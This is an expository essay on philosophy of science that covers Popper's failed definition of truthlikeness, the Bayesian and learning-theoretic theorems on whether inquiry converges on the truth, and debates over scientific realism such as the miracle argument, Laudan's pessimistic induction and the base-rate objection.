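Popper expected even the best current theories to turn out false. If so, science replaces one false theory with another, and it is not obvious why this counts as progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes the problem as how to combine the views that inquiry aims at truth, that it makes progress and that its theories are probably false. Anyone who holds all three must say that some false theories are closer to the truth than others. Popper wanted to be able to say "with a good conscience" that Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps untrue, is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's (quoted in Johansson,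 *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, 2016).

The idea of truthlikeness is clear in simple cases. The solar system has eight planets, so someone who thinks it has nine is closer to the truth than someone who thinks it has nine billion. Truthlikeness is different from probability. The claim that the number of planets is zero or more is certain to be true, but it is very far from the whole truth.

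In 1963 Popper proposed a general definition. Everything that follows logically from a theory is one of its consequences, and each consequence is either true or false. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if one of these conditions holds:

- A has all of B's true consequences and some more, and has no false consequence that B lacks.
- A lacks some of B's false consequences and adds none of its own, and has all of B's true consequences.

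Eleven years later David Miller, a former research assistant of Popper's, and the logician Pavel Tichý independently proved that a false theory can never meet either condition. Oddie notes in *Popper on Truthlikeness* (1986) that Carl Hempel had proved a slightly narrower result in 1970 without publishing it.

Suppose, for example, that it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says that it is cold. Another says that it is cold and rainy, which seems better because it adds a truth, but it also adds a falsehood, "it is cold and rainy", which does not follow from "it is cold". A third says that it is cold and dry. Dropping "dry" from this forecast would remove a falsehood, but it would also lose a truth. "Either it is not cold or it is dry" is true, since it is not cold, and it follows from "cold and dry" but not from "cold" alone.

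*Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the general proof. Let A be a false theory, so that it has at least one false consequence, *f*.

1. Suppose A has a true consequence *a* that B lacks. Then "*a* and *f*" is false, and it follows from A. It does not follow from B, because *a* would then follow from B as well. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, and fails the first condition.
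2. Suppose instead that B has a false consequence *g* that A lacks. Then "either not *f* or *g*" is true, because *f* is false, and it follows from B because *g* does. It does not follow from A, because together with *f* it would imply *g*. So A lacks a true consequence that B has, and fails the second condition.

The proof assumes only that A is false. On Popper's definition, Newton's theory is therefore no closer to the truth than the statement that it is either raining or not.

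Popper admitted the mistake. He was tempted to compare only the true consequences of theories, but then one could improve any false theory by adding claims to it. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". He later suggested that logic alone might not be able to define truthlikeness, and that we may have to judge it relative to the problems we want to solve. He also said that scientists could use the idea without a formal definition. They do use it, but without a definition, Quine's complaint that nobody has defined "nearer" for theories remains unanswered.

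### Counting errors

Tichý proposed instead to compare the situation a theory describes with the actual one. If it is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy, windy" contains one error and "cold, dry, still" contains three. Counting errors ranks the first forecast as closer to the truth, which Popper's definition could not do.

Forecasts that leave something open are harder to score. "It is hot" is compatible with four kinds of weather, which contain zero, one, one and two errors, so one could give it the average, 1. A statement that excludes nothing gets 1.5, while the false forecast "hot, rainy, still" gets 1, so a false forecast can now be closer to the truth than an empty truth. But averaging also counts some true statements as further from the truth than less informative ones. "It is hot or dry" gets 1.5, while the less informative "it is hot, dry or windy" gets about 1.43, though both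 are true.

The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto avoids this by totalling the errors in all the kinds of weather a forecast allows, adding the smallest number of errors in any one of them, and halving the result. "Hot or dry" then scores 4.5 and "hot, dry or windy" scores 5, so the more informative truth is closer. But "cold and dry" scores 3.5 and "cold, dry, still" scores 3, so a forecaster gets closer to the truth by adding another mistake. In *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, Oddie (2013) proves that this kind of difficulty is general. Any account that combines a strong version of the likeness approach with the principles of either rival approach has the same defect as Popper's definition.

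### Miller's objection

Miller raised a more basic problem. Call the weather *minnesotan* if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, meaning that it is either both or neither. Call it *arizonan* if it is hot if and only if it is windy. The actual weather is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan. Anyone can translate the forecasts into these terms, but the error counts change:

| Forecast | Errors | Translation | Errors |
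|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

In the new words, the forecast that was closest to the truth is the furthest from it. Someone who grew up with these words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan", so the problem remains even if "minnesotan" seems to us an artificial word with a complicated definition. The same is true of "green" and "grue", where each word can be defined using the other vocabulary.

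One reply is that only some words pick out real features of the world. We cannot work out which ones by logic, but we might through science. Rain has causes and effects of its own, such as clouds and wet ground, whereas "minnesotan" weather includes both hot, rainy days and cold, dry ones, which have little in common. If we do not yet know which features are real, we can divide our credence among the candidates. On this reply, every judgement of truthlikeness depends on a fallible view about the world's basic features.

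Tichý, and later Oddie, replied that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. In the original words, hot, rainy, windy weather differs from cold, rainy, windy weather in one respect. In the new words, the corresponding possibilities differ in every respect. If these differences are essential to the possibilities, the translation is wrong and there is no contradiction. But then two forecasters with different vocabularies would not be talking about the same weather, and could not say which of them was closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a realist who wants to avoid this has to say that some vocabularies are better than others, which is the first reply again.

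### Estimating closeness without knowing the truth

Some critics thought that truthlikeness would be useless even with a good definition, because we do not need it if we know the truth and cannot tell how close we are if we do not. Niiniluoto replied that we can estimate it by multiplying the number of errors a hypothesis would contain under each possibility by our credence in that possibility, then adding up the results.

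Suppose a forecaster knows that exactly two of three conditions (hot, rainy and windy) will hold tomorrow, and thinks each pair equally likely. The forecast "hot, rainy, windy" is certainly false, but it will contain exactly one error. "Hot, rainy, still" has a one-in-three chance of being true, but its expected number of errors is (0 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.33. So a hypothesis we know to be false can be our best estimate of the truth, which Popper wanted to be able to say.

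The method requires credences, and Popper would have rejected this use of them. He treated corroboration as a sign of truthlikeness, but a good test record is evidence that a theory is close to the truth about untested cases only if we may reason inductively from tested ones. Salmon's objection therefore applies here too.

Learning something true does not always bring us closer to the truth. Someone who believes there are either seven planets or a hundred, and then learns there are more than seven, will conclude there are a hundred. She has reasoned correctly from a true discovery, but her belief is now much further from the truth.

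*A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (Romero, November 2026) scores particular claims by how well they agree with measurements, a more modest aim than measuring distance from the whole truth. Suppose two resistors measure 100 and 200 ohms, and a model predicts 90 and 240. The first value is off by 10% and scores 0.9, the second is off by 20% and scores 0.8, and the model scores the average, 0.85.

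Romero shows that a version of Miller's problem returns. Suppose we replace "240 ohms" with two claims, "at least 240" and "at most 240". The first scores 0.8 and the second, which agrees with the measurement, scores 1, so the model's average rises to 0.9 although its content is the same. Romero proposes choosing the basic claims to suit the scientific question and keeping them fixed when comparing models.

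The ranking of models also depends on the choice of scale. A rival model that gives 98 and 250 ohms scores 0.865, higher than the first model. But if we express both errors as fractions of a 200-ohm operating range, the first model scores higher, by 0.875 to 0.87. Measurement errors can also distort the scores. If a faulty meter reads 110 ohms when the resistance is 100, a model that gives 110 gets a perfect score. Romero therefore recommends checking whether a ranking stays the same under other reasonable choices and when known measurement errors are taken into account.

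Some rankings survive any change of scales or weights. A model that gives 98 and 210 ohms always ranks above one that gives 90 and 240, because it is closer on both resistors. Similarly, Einstein's theory gives more accurate values than Newton's for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight, and almost the same values wherever Newton's theory works well. As long as we compare the theories by the quantities that physicists ordinarily measure, Popper could justifiably call Einstein's the better approximation. This leaves open whether Einstein was also closer to the truth about what gravity is.

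## Does inquiry converge on the truth in the long run? Theorems from 1938 to today

Even if Einstein's theory is closer to the truth than Newton's, that does not show that physics will ever reach a true theory. Peirce could only hope that enough inquiry would lead to the truth. Since 1938, philosophers and mathematicians have proved that it does under certain conditions, but inquirers who meet those conditions may never be able to tell that they have reached the truth.

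### Reichenbach's wager

Reichenbach's comparison with the fisherman rests on a precise argument. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from a book he published in 1938, he agrees with Hume that nobody can prove that an inductive conclusion is true, but denies that induction needs such a proof. If a doctor does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else can, the patient has good reason to have it. The doctor knows from experience that the operation is the only chance, whereas Reichenbach wanted to show without relying on experience that induction is our only chance.

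Reichenbach took the aim of induction to be finding the limit of a frequency. In an endless series of bolts, let *f*ₙ be the fraction of the first *n* that are defective. The frequency has the limit *p* if, for any margin we choose, there is a point in the series after which *f*ₙ always stays within that margin of *p*. Reichenbach's rule, known as the straight rule, is to guess after *n* observations that the limit is *f*ₙ. If there is a limit, the guesses must eventually come within any margin of it and stay there, because they are the observed frequencies. No method can find a limit that doesn't exist, so if any method works, the straight rule does.

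A clairvoyant might also name the right limit, but Reichenbach pointed out that we would have to use induction to check her record. His argument covers only limits, though, and a clairvoyant who could predict every toss of a fair coin would be far more useful than someone who had correctly concluded that half the tosses land heads.

The argument also doesn't establish how long convergence takes. Suppose that none of the first million bolts is defective, but every second bolt after that is. The limit is 50%, and the straight rule needs 50 million bolts to get within one percentage point of it. Many other rules converge to the same limit. One such rule adds 1,000/*n* to the observed frequency, up to a maximum of 100%. After 2,000 clean bolts it gives an absurd estimate of 50% defective, but the correction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Reichenbach knew about such rules and preferred the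 straight rule as the least risky, but he thought the choice did not matter much because they all lead to the same value in the end. The choice matters a great deal to an inspector who has to decide this week whether to ship, because the rules can give very different estimates in the short run.

Reichenbach admitted that the world might be too disorderly for frequencies to settle down. According to *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026), the claim that they do settle down is a scientific hypothesis, so it is not certain, though it is as well confirmed as any other. When a frequency fails to settle in a particular experiment, scientists look for a disturbing cause and keep the hypothesis, much as astronomers kept Newton's theory when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. The evidence for the hypothesis is itself inductive, so it is good enough for people who already trust induction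 but cannot help Reichenbach answer Hume.

### Three people and a coin

Bayesians reach a stronger conclusion by starting from credences. Say that a coin lands heads either 50% or 70% of the time. Maria's credence that it is the 70% coin is 1%, Tom's is 99% and Ruth's is zero. They watch 100 tosses, and 70 land heads. The probability of the sequence they saw is 0.7^70 × 0.3^30 if the coin is biased and 0.5^100 if it is fair. The first number is about 3,700 times the second. By Bayes' theorem, each person multiplies the odds they started with by this ratio:

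| | Odds on 70% before | Odds on 70% after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 to 99 | about 38 to 1 | 97% |
| Tom | 99 to 1 | about 370,000 to 1 | 99.9997% |
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maria and Tom also end up with nearly the same prediction for the next toss. Before the experiment, she put the chance of heads at 50.2% and he put it at 69.8%. Afterwards, she put it at 69.5% and he put it at 70.0%.

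This would have happened with almost any long run of tosses from the biased coin. If someone starts with odds *O*, then after *n* tosses with *h* heads the odds are:

*O* × 1.4^*h* × 0.6^(*n* − *h*)

By the law of large numbers, the proportion of heads from the biased coin approaches 70%, so the odds eventually grow by an average of about 8.6% a toss, without limit. The starting odds are a fixed factor, which this growth eventually outweighs. Starting at 1% rather than 99% delays Maria by about 112 tosses. Someone who started with a credence of one in a trillion would typically need about 340 tosses to reach 50%. Ruth's credence will stay at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

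The American statistician Leonard Savage proved a general result of this kind in 1954. If there is a finite number of hypotheses, each begins with some credence, and they assign different probabilities to the observations, then credence in the true one tends to 1 as independent observations accumulate. The mathematician Joseph Doob had already proved a much broader theorem in 1949. Let *H* be any hypothesis that the complete, infinite series of observations would settle, and let X₁, …, Xₙ be the first *n* of them. Then, with probability 1:

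P(*H* | X₁, …, Xₙ) → 1 if *H* is true, and → 0 if *H* is false

The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian's present credence is the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Before the first toss, Maria knows that her 1% credence will become about 1.4% if the coin lands heads and 0.6% if it lands tails, and the weighted average of these is exactly 1%. Doob showed that bounded quantities with this property almost always settle on a value. Since the complete observations would determine whether *H* is true, credence in *H* can settle only on 0 or 1.

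David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that opinions merge. Take two people with credences P and Q, and suppose that P gives some probability to every event to which Q does. As they make the same observations, the largest difference between their credences about any future event *A* shrinks to zero, with probability 1 according to Q:

max over *A* of |P(*A* | X₁, …, Xₙ) − Q(*A* | X₁, …, Xₙ)| → 0

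Maria and Tom meet the condition in both directions, so each is certain that they will end up agreeing. The theorem guarantees agreement only according to Q. Ruth, for example, is certain that the coin is fair, and Tom has not ruled that out, so by the theorem she is certain that he will come to agree with her, but Tom thinks the chance of that is 1%.

### What the Bayesian theorems assume

Doob's guarantee covers only hypotheses that the believer has considered. If the coin lands heads 65% of the time, 1,000 tosses might include 650 heads. The evidence would then favour 70% over 50% by about 2 × 10^17 to 1, and Tom and Maria would both be practically certain of something false. They could notice that a 70% coin would produce 650 or fewer heads less than once in a thousand runs, but they would never discover their error just by applying Bayes' theorem to their two hypotheses. Spreading their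 credence over every possible rate, as the bolt inspector did, would solve the problem for a coin, but scientists cannot spread credence over theories that nobody has thought of.

Convergence also requires observations that can distinguish between the hypotheses. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes someone who must infer from a record of tosses both a coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. She can expect to learn the bias but not the denomination. Likewise, physicists who divide their credence differently between Bohm's and Everett's versions of quantum mechanics will keep disagreeing whatever they observe.

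Probability 1 is also weaker than logical certainty. A fair coin could land heads 70% of the time forever, although the probability of this is zero, and everyone except Ruth would then converge on the wrong answer. In 100 tosses, a fair coin lands heads at least 70 times in about one run in 25,000.

Belot reports results, published by the statistician David Freedman in 1963, showing that being open-minded is sometimes not enough to reach the truth. When each trial has a finite number of possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, someone converges on the true chances if she gives some credence to every range of values around them, however narrow. That condition is not always enough when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as when a detector may record any number of particles. For any two hypotheses about the chances, there is then a prior that leaves the true one open and still leads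 almost surely to certainty in the other. Other priors converge on the truth in every such case, but one has to choose them with care.

### Whether Bayesians must be overconfident

The probability 1 in Doob's theorem is the believer's own probability. Belot charges that this forbids Bayesians to admit they might fail to reach the truth, even on questions where we should expect them to fail.

Suppose a machine prints an endless series of 0s and 1s, and someone wants to know whether it will eventually print only 0s. She gives half her credence to the hypothesis that the digits are like tosses of a fair coin forever. She gives the other half to the hypothesis that they are random up to some point and 0 from then on. She divides this second half among the possible switching points, giving half of it to a switch at the start, a quarter to a switch after one digit, an eighth to a switch after two,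 and so on. By Doob's theorem, she is certain that her credence will settle on the right answer.

If the machine prints 1, 0, 0, her credence that it will end in 0s forever rises to 58%. It prints another 1, and her credence falls to 6%. Five 0s then bring it back to 57%, and another 1 drops it to 0.1%. If the machine always prints enough 0s to bring her above 50% and then a 1, she will keep changing her mind forever. She gave a total probability of zero to this series and all others on which her credence would not converge to the truth.

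Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many series of this kind. He also proves that any prior that stays open to both answers, whatever the data so far, fails on most series, in a topological sense of "most". Suppose two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a series. Topologists count a set of series as large if the player who moves second can always force the finished series into it. Here the second player can force a series on which the prior fails. On each turn, she adds 0s until the believer's credence passes 50% and then 1s until it falls below. But a set can be large in this sense and still be improbable. A fair coin, for example, has zero probability of producing a series on which this particular believer keeps changing her mind.

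Belot objects that Bayesian theory rules out "a reasonable epistemological modesty" about whether Bayesians will succeed on such questions. He does not blame them for failing, since other methods fail too. He anticipates the reply that the troublesome series are as far-fetched as Descartes's demon. He answers that, unlike in the demon's case, observation eventually refutes every false hypothesis about which series the machine is printing. He also rejects banning priors that stay open to both answers. If a physical system may be either chaotic or periodic in some very complicated way, he thinks it would be strange to require a scientist to believe that some finite set of data could settle the matter for good.

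Simon Huttegger argued in 2015 that most of the worry disappears if we consider a very large but finite number of observations, which is all that anyone ever makes. He seems right about any opinion the woman watching the machine will actually hold. At any finite stage she gives some credence to being wrong at that stage, so she need not be overconfident. But she is still certain of what would happen if the machine ran forever.

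Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Bayesians can avoid even that certainty by giving up countable additivity, the rule that credence in an infinite list of incompatible possibilities must equal the sum of the credences in each. Someone who thinks that a whole number has been chosen with no number favoured breaks this rule, since she gives each number zero credence but is certain that one was chosen. Without the rule, Doob's theorem no longer holds, and a Bayesian can give some credence to failing to converge on the truth. Gong et al. showed that the "modest" credences Elga proposed can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, and they argue that such credences are not really modest.

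More recent work narrows the objection. *Pride and Probability* shows that convergence to the truth is typical, in Belot's own topological sense, for several natural classes of question. Every sufficiently complex class, however, contains questions for which convergence is not typical.

Belot's argument shows that someone cannot cite Doob's theorem as evidence that she will reach the truth, because she would be relying on her prior to justify that same prior. But the argument is less damaging to Bayesian practice, where people usually treat a prior as a simplified model that may be wrong. For example, Tom can calculate that his credence will converge and still suspect that the person tossing the coin is cheating.

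### Questions that evidence can and cannot settle

Other convergence theorems do not use credences. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, a former student of Reichenbach's, developed this approach in the 1960s. Mark Gold arrived at it independently in 1967 while studying how someone could learn a language from examples, and Kevin Kelly worked it out at length in a 1996 book. The field is now called formal learning theory.

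A method, in this theory, is any rule that produces a conjecture from the observations so far. *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (Schulte and Juhl, 1996) gives the standard definitions. A hypothesis is verifiable if, whenever it is true, a finite number of observations will prove it, and refutable if, whenever it is false, a finite number will disprove it. It is decidable in the limit if there is a method that, whatever the truth, eventually settles permanently on the right answer.

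Suppose an ornithologist wants to know whether all ravens are black, and that she will eventually see any raven that is not. Like the laws Popper discussed, "all ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. It is still decidable in the limit, because she can say that all ravens are black until she sees one that is not, and from then on say that they are not all black. Her answer is right from the start if all ravens are black, and otherwise from the first exception onwards.

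A sceptic who refuses to go beyond the evidence does worse. If all ravens are black, he never answers the question of whether they are (Schulte 2005, *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*). This argument against scepticism does not assume that nature is uniform, since it allows that the next raven may be white. It shows that anyone who will not risk being wrong cannot be sure of ever getting the answer.

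The ornithologist gets no signal that she has reached the truth. After she has seen a million black ravens, her belief may be true and permanent, but she would have the same evidence if the next raven were white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

Some questions can be decided in the limit even though no finite evidence could verify or refute either answer. Suppose we know that the limiting frequency of heads for a coin is either 1/4 or 3/4. Any finite run of tosses is compatible with both, but we can decide between them in the limit by always choosing the value closer to the observed frequency. If the limit is 1/4, the observed frequency eventually stays below 1/2, and from then on the method is always right. That point could come very late. If 75% of the first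 million tosses land heads and 25% of the later ones do, the method gives the wrong answer until about the two-millionth toss. Schulte and Juhl use the example against Popper. Someone who keeps a conjecture until observations contradict it would never abandon either value, so she would stay wrong forever if she began with the wrong one.

For some questions even this modest success is impossible. Schulte and Juhl ask whether there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle, and imagine a demon who controls what physicists discover. He keeps revealing new kinds until the physicists, following their method, conclude that there are infinitely many. Then he reveals nothing until they conclude that there are finitely many, and starts again. If they settle on "infinitely many", he never reveals another kind, and if they settle on "finitely many", he reveals new kinds forever, so either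 way they are wrong. If they never settle, they have not decided the question. The argument works against every possible method. Belot's machine poses the same problem if 1 stands for a year in which physicists discover a new kind of particle and 0 for a year in which they do not.

| Claim | If true, will observations prove it? | If false, will they refute it? | Can a method settle on the right answer? |
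|---|---|---|---|
| Some raven is not black | Yes | No | Yes |
| All ravens are black | No | Yes | Yes |
| The limiting frequency is 1/4, not 3/4 | No | No | Yes |
| There are finitely many kinds of particle | No | No | No |

A similar demon defeats any method for finding out whether a frequency has a limit. He makes the frequency swing between 1/3 and 2/3 whenever the method's answer is yes, and holds it steady whenever the answer is no. So although Reichenbach's straight rule finds the limit if there is one, no method can reliably settle whether there is.

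The answers in the table depend on what the inquirer can assume. *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2022) considers the possibility that a white raven stays hidden forever. If that can happen, the ornithologist could see the same endless series of black ravens whether or not all ravens are black, so no method can decide the question. She can then hope to settle only whether all the ravens that anyone observes are black. If she can assume, for example, that every kind of raven eventually turns up, whether all ravens are black becomes decidable again.

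It is not yet known whether Bayesians can always do as well as other inquirers. The philosopher John Earman conjectured that if any method decides a question in the limit, some method that follows Bayes' theorem does too. Cory Juhl proved this in 1997 for cases with only two possible kinds of observation, such as green and blue emeralds. The general case was still open when the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy revised its account in June 2026.

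### What the long run implies for the short run

Salmon objected that a method can converge in the limit and still give absurd answers for an arbitrarily long time, as the 1,000/*n* rule does. Learning theorists answer that inquirers also want to reach the truth without needless changes of mind, and that this goal strongly limits what they should conjecture now.

The standard example is Goodman's emeralds, which we assume are either all green, or green up to some number in the order of examination and blue from then on. A person who conjectures "all green" until she sees a blue emerald will change her mind at most once. Another person sees two green emeralds and conjectures that all later ones will be blue. If green ones keep appearing, he must eventually switch to "all green" to be sure of reaching the truth. A blue emerald may then appear and force a second change. Only projecting "green"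 guarantees at most one change.

This reasoning does not depend on vocabulary, since people who say "grue" and "bleen" would count the same changes of mind. It does depend on which series are possible, and under some other assumptions the same goal favours projecting "grue". It gives a reason for following a rule, which helps a researcher choose where to start, but it is not evidence that emeralds are green. Kelly compares the simplest hypothesis to a straight highway and the alternatives to back roads that lead to the same place with more turns.

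Most scientific hypotheses are statistical, and observations never strictly refute them. A million tails in a row are logically compatible with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Genin and Kelly extended the theory to such cases in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017). They require a method's chance of giving the right answer to approach 100% as the sample grows, rather than requiring the method to settle on the truth.

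It is possible in this sense to decide whether a coin is exactly fair. One suitable rule is to answer "fair" if the frequency of heads after *n* tosses is within *n*^(−1/4) of one half. This margin is 10 percentage points after 10,000 tosses and one point after 100 million. It shrinks slowly enough that a fair coin will almost always stay inside it, but any biased coin will eventually fall outside. If the coin lands heads 50.5% of the time, the rule will almost always give the answer "fair" until about 1.6 billion tosses. Someone who still gets the answer "fair" therefore cannot tell whether the coin is fair or she has not tossed it enough to detect a bias.

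## What the record of science shows about accepted theories, 1962 to 2026

The convergence theorems describe someone who applies one method forever to a fixed set of hypotheses. Scientists change their hypotheses, their instruments and sometimes their questions, so whether they are getting closer to the truth is partly a historical matter. Since the 1960s, philosophers have used the record of once-accepted theories to argue about this. More recently, research teams have measured how often published findings hold up when someone repeats the study.

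### Kuhn on progress

Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who became a historian of science, published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. He argued that textbooks make the growth of science look smoother than it was. Most of the time, scientists in a field share what Kuhn called a paradigm, which includes assumptions about what the world contains, which problems matter and what a good solution looks like. Newtonian physicists, for instance, agreed that they should explain a motion by finding the forces and applying *F* = *ma*. Knowledge accumulates within a paradigm, but scientists also find problems that the paradigm cannot handle, such as Mercury's orbit in Newtonian physics. If enough of these problems accumulate, a crisis follows, and a new paradigm may replace the old one.

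Kuhn called successive paradigms incommensurable, meaning that there is no neutral standard for comparing them. Some readers took him to mean that scientists have no rational way to choose between paradigms. Critics objected, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* recounts, that scientists on opposite sides do persuade one another. Jean Perrin's experiments on the random jiggling of tiny grains in water, for example, convinced many who had doubted that atoms existed. Kuhn also rejected the radical reading. He said that both sides value accuracy, consistency, wide scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that they may weigh these differently and no rule determines the choice when the values conflict.

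Kuhn thought that science progresses, since later theories solve more problems more precisely, but he denied that they come ever closer to the truth about nature. He compared science to evolution by natural selection, which produces better-adapted organisms without heading towards a goal. Aristotle thought a stone fell because it was moving to its natural place, not because anything pulled it. Newton introduced a force that pulls it. In Einstein's theory there is no such force, and a falling stone follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime. Kuhn saw no consistent direction in this sequence, and thought that in some important respects Einstein's theory was closer to Aristotle's than to Newton's.

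The later theories in this sequence predict measured quantities more accurately. Kuhn could accept that, because he counted better predictions as better problem-solving. Scientific realists hold that the best theories of mature sciences are at least approximately true, including what they say about things nobody can observe. Kuhn disagreed with them about whether better predictions are evidence of truth about those unobservable things.

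### The miracle argument

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the accepted theories of mature sciences are typically approximately true, because realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle." J. J. C. Smart had made a similar argument in 1963. If electrons exist and behave roughly as physicists think, that explains why cloud chambers and electric meters work as they do. Otherwise, it would be a coincidence that so many instruments behave as if electrons existed. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to within one part in a billion.

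The argument that scientific theories succeed because they are at least approximately true is an inference to the best explanation, so one way to resist it is to offer another explanation. In 1980 van Fraassen pointed out that scientists discard theories that fail, so the surviving theories are bound to be successful, just as the surviving mice are the ones that run from cats. Jarrett Leplin replied that this explains why scientists hold successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds. In the same way, auditions explain why a choir is full of good singers, but not why any one member can sing.

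Selection also does not explain why theories succeed at predictions that played no part in their selection. In 1818 Siméon-Denis Poisson, while judging a prize competition, deduced from Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light that a bright spot should appear at the centre of a round disc's shadow. Poisson thought this absurd and offered it as an objection. Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. But Fresnel thought light waves were vibrations in the ether, a material medium filling all space, and physicists no longer believe this medium exists.

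### Laudan's list

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) listed twelve theories that he considered successful in their day but wrong about the basic things they described. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the theory that disease comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, and the phlogiston theory, which held that burning objects release a special substance. The strongest cases are the ethers and caloric, the weightless fluid that many scientists identified with heat. The caloric theory explained how heat spreads and its role in chemical reactions. Laplace, who accepted the theory, also corrected Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low. He pointed out that a sound wave warms the air it compresses, which makes the air springier and the sound faster.

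Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms refer to real things, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose central terms do not. If most successful theories of the past were wrong in this way, he suggested, we should hesitate to infer that today's successful theories are approximately true. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction. Scientists' confidence in a theory offers little protection against this kind of error. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

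Laudan also argued that theories about real things often fail. Most eighteenth-century chemists abandoned the atomic theory because they found it of little use, and Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift made little headway for decades. Meanwhile, geologists who held that continents do not move sideways did successful science until the 1960s.

Laudan's ratio of six to one is a guess, because he did not count theories, and it is not clear how anyone would. Some of the theories he listed were also not very successful. Doctors who bled patients to rebalance their fluids made no predictions as precise as Poisson's, and often did harm.

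Putnam had limited his claim to mature sciences, which would exclude cases like this one. Laudan replied that realists usually define a mature science as one in which new theories preserve old ones as special cases, which makes it true by definition that mature theories survive, at least in part. He added that the ether theories belonged to nineteenth-century physics, which Putnam counted as mature. Realists could instead require that a theory has correctly predicted something unexpected. That would probably exclude the theory of bodily fluids, but it would not exclude the ether theories.

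According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, some realists answer the pessimistic induction by arguing that enough carries over from old theories to new ones to justify optimism about current science. Others argue that the induction is fallacious.

### What survives a change of theory

Fresnel worked out formulas for how much light a surface reflects. Light travels about 1.5 times as fast in air as in glass, and for light that hits the glass straight on, the formulas give a reflected share of

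((1.5 − 1) / (1.5 + 1))² = 0.04, or 4%

Fresnel derived his formulas for the reflection and refraction of light from assumptions about vibrations in the ether. Physicists today derive the same formulas from Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields, with no ether. The British philosopher John Worrall concluded in 1989 that successful theories tend to be right about structure, meaning the relations their equations describe, even when they are wrong about the things that stand in those relations.

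The Greek philosopher Stathis Psillos proposed in 1999 that we should believe the parts of a theory that scientists needed to derive its successful predictions. To predict the speed of sound in air, for example, Laplace needed to assume that compression heats the air and that the heat has no time to escape, both of which physicists still believe. He did not need to assume that heat is a fluid.

Equations often survive only approximately. Newton's formula for momentum is too low by about five parts in a billion at the speed at which the Earth orbits the sun, but at 90% of the speed of light the true value is 2.3 times Newton's. Some successful theories, such as phlogiston theory, had few equations to pass on. Kyle Stanford has raised a more serious objection. Realists use present science to identify which parts of a past theory were responsible for its success, so those parts would naturally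 agree with present science. To apply the distinction to our own theories, we would have to know which of their parts are unnecessary to their success before later science shows us.

In principle, Psillos's test does not require hindsight, because we can check whether a derivation still works when we leave an assumption out. But physicists of Maxwell's time could not see how waves could exist without a medium, so they would have said that Fresnel's derivation needed the ether.

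Even the parts of a theory that scientists used to derive an accurate prediction can be wrong. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) describes an example from the physics of metals. At a given temperature, the ratio of heat conductivity to electrical conductivity is nearly the same for all metals. In 1900 Paul Drude explained this by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of ordinary particles, and his value for the ratio was close to the measured one. The ratio depends on the electrons' heat capacity multiplied by the square of their speed. Physicists later used quantum theory to show that Drude's figure for the heat capacity was about a hundred times too large and his figure for the squared speed about a hundred times too small, so the errors cancelled.

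This seems to be a case of the lucky success that Putnam and Smart thought too improbable to take seriously. But Drude's theory was right that electrons carry the current, and it failed other tests. For example, it implied that metals should hold much more heat than they do. A theory may get one prediction right by coincidence, but it is unlikely to do so across many different kinds of test.

### How many candidate theories are true

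Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that Putnam and Laudan both leave out a number they need, the proportion of theories that are true. They compare a theory's success to a positive result on a medical test. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, the test always detects it, and 5% of healthy people also test positive, then about 51 of every 1,000 people will test positive. Because the disease is so rare, only one of those 51 (about 2%) will be ill.

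The same applies to theories. Suppose that scientists consider 10,000 candidate theories, that 1% of them are true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5% of the false ones do too. Then 100 true theories and 495 false ones succeed, so a successful theory has a 100/595 chance of being true, or about 17%. The answer changes greatly with the share of candidates that are true, known as the base rate:

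| Candidate theories that are true | Successful theories that are true |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |

The miracle argument shows only that false theories rarely succeed. If true theories are rarer than successful false ones, most successful theories will be false. The same point weakens the pessimistic induction. We would expect the ratio Laudan guessed, six false successes for every true one, if 0.8% of past candidates were true and only 5% of false ones succeeded. His list is therefore compatible with success being a good sign of truth, and a realist can say that scientists now choose among much better candidates than they used to.

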